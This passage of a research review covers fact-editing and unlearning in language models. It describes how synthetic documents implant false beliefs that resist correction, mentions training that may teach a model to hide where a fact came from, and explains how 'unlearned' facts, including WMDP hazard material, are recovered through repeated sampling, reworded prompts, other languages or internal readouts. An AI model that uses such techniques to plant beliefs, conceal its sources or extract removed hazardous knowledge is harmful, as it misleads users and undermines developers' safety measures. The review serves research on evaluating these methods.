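The benchmarks have related problems. In their 2021 paper, Hase and colleagues treated "a viper is venomous" as independent of "a viper is a vertebrate". The 2024 paper notes that if we learn a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, we should change our estimate of whether it is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. Both can be right, since people already know about vipers, but the example shows how hard it is to label a fact as one that must not change. Other test items, such as the claim that half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck, are too vague to have one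 right answer. Most tests also involve changing a true answer to a false one, which is easier than correcting a mistake.

The remaining problems concern the model. If it has many personas, it is unclear which persona's belief an edit changes. Nothing in its training taught it to revise beliefs, so a few steps of training on "Beyoncé's latest album is" may not cause anything like revision. A model can also express 80% confidence either by giving an answer a probability of 0.8 or by always writing "I am 80% sure". Raising the probability to 0.95 may leave the stated 80% unchanged.

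### An exact standard

To get a standard they could compute, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world from Wikidata. They wrote a corpus of 204 million tokens in a simple formal language and trained an 83-million-parameter model on it from scratch. Some facts in this world make others likely. Where people studied, for example, affects their probable occupation. A Bayesian model of the same corpus gives the exact probability that each claim should have after an edit:

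$$p(o_d) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid o_u)\, p(o_u)$$

Here $o_u$ is a possible place of study and $o_d$ an occupation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an edit gives a probability of 0.95 that a person studied at a school where 60% of graduates become architects, and 0.05 that they studied at one where 10% do. The probability that the person is an architect should then be 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.575. A test that only allows for consequences that are certain could not use this case.

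The edits always installed the new answer. But when an edit should also have changed the most likely answer to a related question, the model gave the right answer only 1% of the time, and its average error in probability in these cases rose from 0.34 to 0.59. For example, after learning that Grace Stone Coates had attended a university in San Salvador, the model failed to change her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, as it should have. Answers about other people barely changed.

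The 1% figure comes from a tiny model that, even before the edits, broke basic rules of probability, such as that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. Hase and colleagues expect that a larger model might do better. Their result is good evidence that an edit can succeed without the model also updating what follows from the edited fact, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens in models that people use.

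### Implanting facts with synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) replaces the single sentence with thousands of documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a description of a world in which the false fact is true, with background, supporting reasons and implications. A language model turns this description into news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents, then revises them. The researchers train the target model on 40,000 such documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model doesn't bring up the fact on unrelated questions.

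This avoids some of the problems on the 2024 list. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of the year might change or some mechanism might preserve it, and the description can specify which. The documents also supply the missing context. However, the researchers work out some of the consequences instead of the model, so a correct answer about one of those consequences may be recalled from the training text.

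Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted them by how strongly the model's existing knowledge should resist:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Before it ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane |
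| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The researchers compared SDF with AlphaEdit, which changes selected parameters directly, and with the most convincing of 20 system prompts written by Claude. Their tests measure three aspects of what they call belief depth.

Generality is whether the model uses an edited fact in tasks that don't mention it. A model that has learned that cakes bake at 450°F should program a smart oven to that temperature and allow for the heat when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. SDF and prompting both did well, but less well on practical tasks involving egregious facts. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It is built for single-sentence edits, so Slocum and colleagues had to split each fact's description into many such edits, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

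False facts implanted by SDF are more robust than those given in a prompt. The researchers told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while SDF models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. In a separate test on six facts, letting Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference.

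The last aspect is the model's internal activity. A classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones usually labelled the implanted fact true and the real one false, after either SDF or prompting. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter classifiers, on a smaller model, to pick out implanted falsehoods. These classifiers caught most of the falsehoods, but missed every SDF fact dated after the training data and three of the five dated before it. Detecting a falsehood this way does not prove that the model disbelieves it, since the synthetic documents contain unusually many words for surprise and a classifier could rely on those words.

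Egregiously false facts were the hardest to implant by editing. The model edited to accept an inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. It is hard to say what this model believes about gravity in the ordinary sense of the word. A method that takes its targets from confident answers would get a different target depending on which question the model was asked.

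With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more kinds of document hardly changed answers to direct questions but greatly improved answers about indirect consequences. Whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none made no clear difference. According to the 2024 paper, a rational model should weigh its sources, but this result does not suggest that the model did so.

### One model for many facts

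SDF needs a new training run for every set of facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) try to avoid this by training one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a tag containing its fact. They then prompt the model with a new false fact in the same tag. They count an answer as belief only if the model acts on the fact and never mentions the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning.

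On simple questions about unseen facts, Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 0.09 without training to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. On questions about indirect consequences, the method came close to ordinary SDF in most categories. It did worse when a user pushed back, and most of the egregious facts were still hard to implant.

Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to penalize any mention of the tag. This raised the scores under push-back, but it may have taught the model to hide where the fact came from. As a check, they looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a readout of the model's internal activity. These words appeared about as rarely for tagged falsehoods as for true statements, whereas in the original model they did appear for the falsehoods.

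They also found a side effect of ordinary SDF when they asked models whether places, substances and companies were real or fictional. Models that had each learned one false fact through SDF lost much of their ability to tell the difference. Their scores on general-knowledge, science and mathematics exams stayed the same, so exams like these would not have revealed the damage. The model trained on many tagged facts kept most of that ability.

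### Whether confidence predicts difficulty

If confident answers are beliefs in any useful sense, they should be harder to replace than less confident ones. Slocum and colleagues tested this on their 24 facts. They gave the original model multiple-choice questions and recorded the log-probability of the option that matched the false fact, normalized against the true one. A low value means the model was confident in the true answer. This log-probability predicted how often the model sided with the false fact after SDF, with an *r*² near 0.6 on most tests. The model's own rating of the false fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 was a weaker predictor.

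An *r*² of 0.6 is substantial, but two features of the test probably inflate it. The researchers chose facts that ranged from plausible to absurd, and a wide range makes a correlation stronger. They also predicted the final level of agreement rather than how much it changed. The original model already agreed with many of the false facts dated after its training data, so part of the correlation reflects only that plausible claims started with higher agreement.

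The tagged model complicates the pattern because facts dated after the training data, which should meet the least resistance, were among its weakest. Sutradhar and Roger's explanation is that the model knew nothing about these events and so attributed the facts to the prompt. When a model has no prior answer, a fact is easier to edit into its parameters, but may stand out if supplied in the prompt.

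In Hase and colleagues' 2021 experiments on zsRE, about 96% of the model's correct answers survived edits to other facts, but only 75% of its wrong answers did, which fits the idea that poorly supported answers change easily. On Wikidata5m, edits carried over to paraphrases better when the old answer had been stable. Agreement after the edit was 90.1% where the model had previously given every paraphrase the same answer, and 77.1% where its answers had been wholly inconsistent. A settled belief may be harder to change, but once an edit does change it, the new answer may hold more consistently across paraphrases. Neither experiment measured probability directly, so this remains a guess.

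### Reinforcing the majority answer

Unsupervised on-policy self-distillation (U-OPSD) makes the model's most common answer more common. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision*, a different team from the one behind BS-T, apply it to mathematics problems without using any correct solutions. For each problem, the method does the following:

1. Sample eight solutions and extract their final answers.
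2. Take the most common answer, and skip the problem if fewer than half of the samples give it.
3. Show one solution that reaches this answer to a frozen teacher copy of the model, as in LEAF-OPD.
4. Train the model towards the teacher on its disagreeing solutions.

If all the samples agree, the method has nothing to correct and skips the problem. Average accuracy on five competition benchmarks, without extended reasoning, was:

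| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0% | 43.6% |
| Majority answer used as a reward | 41.8% | 43.5% |
| Self-distillation with correct solutions | 46.3% | 52.0% |
| U-OPSD | 49.5% | 54.3% |

With extended reasoning, U-OPSD improved the models by only about two points and roughly tied with the version that had the correct solutions. Li and colleagues report results from the checkpoint that scored best on the benchmarks and have not yet repeated each run with several random seeds, so small differences are weak evidence.

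When the majority is wrong, the method trains in the wrong direction. Suppose five of eight solutions end in 12 and three end in 15, the correct answer. The teacher sees a solution that leads to 12, and the model learns to steer away from the three correct solutions it trains on. In a check on 64 problems, 13.3% of the majority answers were wrong. The share is probably higher among problems that affect training, because the method skips problems on which all the solutions agree, and those tend to be easier. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model's accuracy limits the method, but they did not test what happens when more of the votes are wrong.

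In tests on the 8-billion-parameter model, raising the majority threshold from the usual 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the score from 57.1% to 44.4%. With eight samples, a threshold of 0.9 requires all of them to agree, which leaves no disagreeing solutions to train on. The model therefore seems to have scored low because it hardly trained, so the result doesn't show whether more reliable votes would help.

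U-OPSD evidently works in mathematics despite some wrong majorities, because a worked solution can guide the teacher. When Li and colleagues showed the teacher only the final answer, accuracy fell below the untrained model's. A simple fact has no worked solution to show. A model trained before Beyoncé's newest album came out would mostly name the previous one when asked for her latest, and training on the majority vote would strengthen the answer that an editor needs to replace.

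## Whether confident answers show what a model knows

Methods that take their targets from a model's answers can act only on what the model outputs. A model might state a private fact in one answer out of fifty, state it only when asked in Hindi, or encode it in its internal activity without ever stating it. Such a fact is unlikely to be among the confident answers, so training against those answers may leave it in place.

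Defenders of these methods can reply that the harm comes from the model's answers. Someone who wants a chatbot to stop giving out their date of birth has little reason to care about internal activity that no user sees. If the aim is to keep the information out of the model's outputs, outputs are the right target. A method that keeps sampling from the model as it changes can also catch answers that only become likely later.

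Five studies from 2025 and 2026 examine what remains in a model after unlearning. They mostly cover established methods such as NPO and RMU. None tested BS-T or BS-S, and only one tested PMC.

### Sampling many answers

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, sample *k* answers to the same question and look at the most revealing one. If $S_j$ scores how much answer *j* reveals, from 0 to 1, their measure is

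$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\Big]$$

If every answer has the same independent chance *p* of revealing the fact, the chance that at least one of *k* answers reveals it is $1-(1-p)^k$. A 2% chance per answer becomes 18% over ten answers and 87% over a hundred, even though greedy decoding might never reveal the fact.

To estimate the measure, they sample *n* = 200 answers per question and count the number *c* that leak. They then calculate the chance that *k* answers picked at random from the 200 would include at least one leak:

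$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 4 of the 200 answers leak, the estimate for ten answers is 0.187. This estimate varies less than one based on a single sample of ten answers, because it uses all 200.

In the TOFU experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had to forget a tenth of the dataset's fictional authors. Its answers were sampled at temperature 1 and top-p 1, which excludes no tokens. A second model judged whether each answer entailed the target response, so the score should also reflect the reworded leaks found in spurious unlearning.

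| Method | Leak in 1 answer | Leak in 128 answers | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

If every question leaked at NPO's average rate of 0.206, nearly all of them would leak at least once in 128 answers. The measured share is 0.745 because some questions leak in most answers and others almost never do.

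Greedy decoding misses many of these leaks. After NPO, 81% of the questions had a safe greedy answer, but 10.7% of the sampled answers to those questions leaked. One reason is that sampling a single unlikely token can make the rest of the answer likely. In a news example, the removed fact was that a driving test costs £45.50. Averaged over only two leaking answers, the model gave the first digit a probability of 0.18, but gave the last digit 0.86 once it had written the earlier ones.

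The retrained model never learned about these authors, yet on 62% of the questions at least one of its 128 answers was counted as correct. It must have been guessing, or the judge was lenient. NPO's score exceeds this baseline by 0.12, which is much less alarming than its raw score of 0.745.

A model can know a fact without giving it as its confident answer, and it can also give the right answer without knowing it, so its answers need to be compared with a retrained model's. When asked about an invented author's field, the NPO model first said geology, but the most revealing of its 128 answers correctly said leadership. The retrained model's most revealing answer was still psychology, so the NPO model had probably kept the fact. Another question asked for the new number of a Polish bus route that used to be 666. A model retrained without the article gave the right answer, 669, within 64 attempts,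 presumably because few numbers are more plausible.

Someone who samples 128 answers also has to work out which one is right. If the removed fact appears twice among many false answers, sampling mainly helps someone who can check the answers another way.

The same problem is worse for multiple-choice questions. A model that picks among four letters at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, so a score that rises over repeated attempts is weak evidence of knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore also had the models answer the WMDP biology questions in their own words. With RMU, leakage increased with the number of samples. With NPO, there was no leakage, but only because the model produced gibberish.

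Top-p mattered more than temperature. With a top-p of 0.2, which usually leaves only one or a few tokens to choose from, leakage on TOFU hardly grew with more samples, even at a temperature of 1. A company can choose such settings when it runs the model itself, but not once other people have the weights.

### Training on the leaks that appear

RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, is the best evidence for the defenders' reply. After some ordinary unlearning, it repeatedly samples answers from the current model, adds to the forget set any that reveal the target response, and trains again. It also adds good answers to the retain set, which may explain why the model kept so much other knowledge.

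RULE resembles on-policy BS-S, but its filter stops the updates from cancelling out at a temperature of 1, which happens with unfiltered GA. In the earlier four-token example, "English" has a probability of 0.70 and is the only leak. Training only on the samples that contain "English" lowers that token's logit by 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 on average, and no other samples raise it again.

A drawback of the filter is that it needs a written copy of the answer to compare the samples with. It may also make the results look better than they are. If the same score is used to select leaks for training and later to evaluate the model, the model can learn to avoid whatever that score detects.

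PMC leaked far less than NPO, which supports the findings of PMC's own researchers. But it preserved much less knowledge of the other authors in this comparison, where the score fell from 0.369 before unlearning to 0.235. A team promoting a competing method ran the comparison, so PMC's result might improve with different tuning.

Both PMC and RULE leak much less than the retrained model. That is fine if the goal is to keep an answer from appearing, but it also means that neither model behaves like one that never learned the fact.

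### Asking in a different way

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, wanted to know why a model stops giving an answer. They measured how much each token of a prompt contributes to it:

$$C(x_i,y) = LP(x,y) - LP(x\setminus\{x_i\},\,y)$$

*LP* is the average log-probability of the answer *y*, computed first with the full prompt *x* and then without the token $x_i$. If deleting "Scotland" from a question lowers this average from −0.5 to −1.7, the word contributes 1.2.

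They applied this to six variants of GA, NPO, RMU and weight subtraction on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. When a model stopped giving the right answer, it usually relied on different words in the question than before. For example, a model that had correctly given 6.5% as a pay rise for health workers in Scotland answered 7% after unlearning, and "Scotland" no longer had much influence on its answer. On news questions, the influential words largely matched those from before unlearning in 70% of cases where the model still gave the right answer, but in only 35% of cases where it no longer did. The gap was much smaller on WMDP, where the figures were 24% and 18%.

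This suggests that unlearning may break the link between a question and its answer without removing the answer. To check, Zhang and colleagues changed only the prompts, kept the weights fixed and used greedy decoding. The table shows how many of the supposedly forgotten answers came back, averaged over the six variants:

| Material | Repeated sampling | Changed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| News | 33.8% | 51.2% |
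| Harry Potter | 15.3% | 30.7% |
| WMDP biology | 31.3% | 54.4% |

Since the model decoded greedily, the removed answer had become its top answer again. This is a serious problem for forget sets built from confident answers, because an answer missing from the set may be the model's top answer to a different prompt.

The percentages probably overstate how much knowledge survived. The experiment tried several versions of each prompt and had no retrained model for measuring how often guessing would succeed. On a four-choice question, three independent guesses include the right answer 58% of the time, so the WMDP figure is the weakest evidence. The researchers also used the original model to choose the new prompts, which an outsider could not normally do. The news and book results are harder to explain by guessing, though the bus route example shows that correct guesses can happen there too.

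The "dilemma" of the title is that stronger unlearning makes recovery harder but damages the model. As training continued, models began to produce nonsense unrelated to any part of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues blame losses that penalize every token in the forget set, including common words such as "when" and "get". BS-T and BS-S could have the same problem, since they also suppress ordinary phrasing, but this has not been tested.

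### Asking in another language

A list of confident answers can also miss a fact because all the questions were in English. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, built a benchmark with 174 combinations of language and script, mainly by translating the TOFU and LUME benchmarks. They taught facts to Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models in one of 27 languages at a time, then used SimNPO, GradDiff or RMU to remove the facts in the same language.

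Their measure compares the unlearned model with the fine-tuned and retrained ones:

$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

Here $p_U$, $p_{FT}$ and $p_O$ are the length-corrected probabilities that the unlearned, fine-tuned and retrained models give the right answer. If these are 0.24, 0.80 and 0.10, then *R* is 0.14/0.70 = 0.20, so unlearning has removed 80% of what the model gained. *R* corrects for guessing by including the retrained model, whereas Zhang and colleagues' recovery rates do not correct for it.

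Skow and colleagues stopped training once a method had removed at least 95% of the gain in the language used for unlearning. In the table, "other languages" means both the question and the answer were in a different language.

| Method | Removed, same language | Removed, other languages | Languages with at least 90% removed | Left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
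| GradDiff | 99.7% | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |

A value above 100% means the model gives the right answer a lower probability than the retrained model does. GradDiff suppresses the right answer too much in some languages and too little in others, which its average of 110.5% obscures.

A large percentage left over can still be a small increase in probability. Teaching a fact raised the probability of the right answer by 0.82 on average in the language of training, but by only 0.09 when both question and answer were in another language. Three quarters of that smaller gain is about 0.07. When only the question changed language, the gain was 0.47, and the three methods removed 91% to 96% of it.

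A test in Hindi shows how narrow the effect of unlearning can be. The researchers unlearned a fact using questions written in the Latin alphabet, with answers in the native script. The probability of the right answer then fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 for a question in the Latin alphabet, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in the native script. Anyone who tested only questions in the Latin alphabet would have concluded that the fact was gone.

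Collecting answers in more languages would help find such cases, but training on all of them damages other abilities more. Skow and colleagues propose COVER, which chooses a small set of languages for unlearning. It uses harmless text to find the languages for which the model's internal representations best match those for the languages left out. With three languages chosen from six, COVER lowered the access remaining in the other three by 8% to 27% compared with the average choice. When models wrote full answers in all six languages, about a quarter of the answers still disclosed the whole fact.

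### Information inside the model

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a fact can stay in a model's internal activity even if no ordinary prompt brings it out. A model's last layer turns its internal state *R*, a list of numbers, into logits. Suppose that changing *R* in a certain direction adds the same amount to every logit. Logits of 3, 2 and 0 might become 8, 7 and 5, for example, but the softmax would give the same probabilities. Information stored along that direction can be read from *R* but doesn't affect the output.

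Their theorem states this with mutual information, *I*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac12 \log\!\Big(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\Big) \qquad I(S;Z\mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

*S* is the sensitive fact, *Z* the next token and *C* the text so far. $\mu_S$ is the average position along the direction for each value of *S*, $N(\mu_S)$ measures how spread out those positions are, and $\tau^2$ is the amount of noise. $\varepsilon$ measures how unevenly a move in that direction changes the logits. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the next token gives no information about *S* beyond what the text already contains, but *R* can give any amount of information about *S*.

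This proves that a model can retain information its outputs don't reveal, but not that unlearning methods produce a direction of this kind.

The researchers trained a separate readout for each layer of the unlearned models on part of the forget set, then tested it on the remaining questions. On TOFU, nearly all the methods leaked more through the readouts than through the normal output. On a news question whose answer was 2005, the NPO model answered 2004, but a readout from one of its later layers gave 2005. The readouts also found considerable leakage after RMU on WMDP. The benchmark's creators had found almost none using simple classifiers, which only had to choose among four options, while the newer readouts wrote free text.

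A readout can also learn information from its own training data. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so unless the training and test sets covered different authors, the readout was trained on other answers about the same people it was tested on. Training the same readout on a retrained model would show how much this matters, but the study lists no such control. The results give good reason to suspect that information remains, but they are a poor measure of how much.

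To remove it, the researchers propose PARS, which trains the model against the best readouts it can find:

$$\min_\theta \Big[\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\,\mathcal{L}_p\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{L}_f$ is the NPO loss and $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the usual loss on the retain set. $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the total error of the readouts on the forget set over a chosen group of layers $L_p$, and $\phi^*$ denotes readouts trained to minimize that error. Because $\mathcal{L}_p$ has a minus sign, the model's overall loss falls when even these readouts fail. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the three terms.

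PARS did only modestly better than NPO on TOFU. Its leakage was 13.0% in single answers, compared with 18.6% for NPO, and 73.7% over 64 sampled answers, compared with 75.9%. The paper's introduction claims "perfect" forgetting and an 82.7% reduction in leakage over 64 answers, but its results table shows a drop from 84.3% to 73.7%, a reduction of about 13%.

The news results are more convincing. NPO lowered word-for-word recall from 56.3 to 0.3, but brief training on a small part of the removed material brought it back to 41.5, compared with 26.8 for PARS. Some of that recovery must be new learning, and measuring how much would require giving a retrained model the same training. Still, the difference between the two methods suggests that models with equally clean outputs can retain different amounts of the material.

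Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, look at the parameters instead. For a given set of texts, they measure how strongly the model's error depends on each parameter, then how much this pattern changes after unlearning. Across 12 methods and four models, they found that methods with similar forgetting scores can change the pattern very differently. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU shifted it by 7.1% on hazardous texts, 6.0% on harmless texts from the same fields and 0.2% on general text. For three other methods, every shift was below 1%.

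Such a shift shows where an update acted but, as Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge, it doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. A small shift makes it less plausible that a broad subject was thoroughly removed, though it doesn't prove that the knowledge remains.

### When outputs are the right target

For privacy in ordinary use, the defenders are right to target confident answers. If a company runs a chatbot and keeps the weights to itself, users can learn a removed fact only from the chatbot's answers. Herrmann and Levinstein's view of belief also gives this some support, since it requires a model to use a representation, and a model may not be using an internal trace that no prompt brings out.

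For unlearning, the outputs that matter are all the answers users could realistically obtain, including rare ones and those in other languages. Confident answers to a fixed list of questions are only a sample of these. Such a sample is also incomplete for editing, because a model can apply an implanted fact in one task and contradict it in another.

Resampling during training makes it more likely that rare leaking answers are found. Suppose a leaking answer has a probability of 2%. Four samples drawn once before training have an 8% chance of including it. Drawing four new samples in each of ten passes raises the chance to 55%, or higher if the answer becomes more likely during training. More samples won't find an answer that appears only in response to a prompt that wasn't used, so the choice of prompts matters at least as much.

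How much leakage is tolerable depends on the fact. A rare correct guess at a novelist's genre hardly matters, particularly if a retrained model would guess it as often. With instructions for a weapon, one correct answer may be enough to cause harm, and the person asking has a strong reason to keep trying.

Suppressing outputs is not enough if the developer publishes the weights, because other people can then choose the decoding settings, read the internal activity or train the model further. A developer who claims that the information is no longer in the model needs evidence from the weights as well as the answers, and none of the tests above can prove that the information is gone.

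A request to delete someone's data may have yet another aim. Ataee and Triantafillou distinguish removing the influence of particular training examples from removing a whole concept or ability. They place TOFU and MUSE's news articles closer to the first and WMDP closer to the second. For the first aim, the standard is a model retrained without those examples, which may still give the right answer. If it does, suppressing the answer completely would miss the standard, even though the person who made the request might have wanted that.
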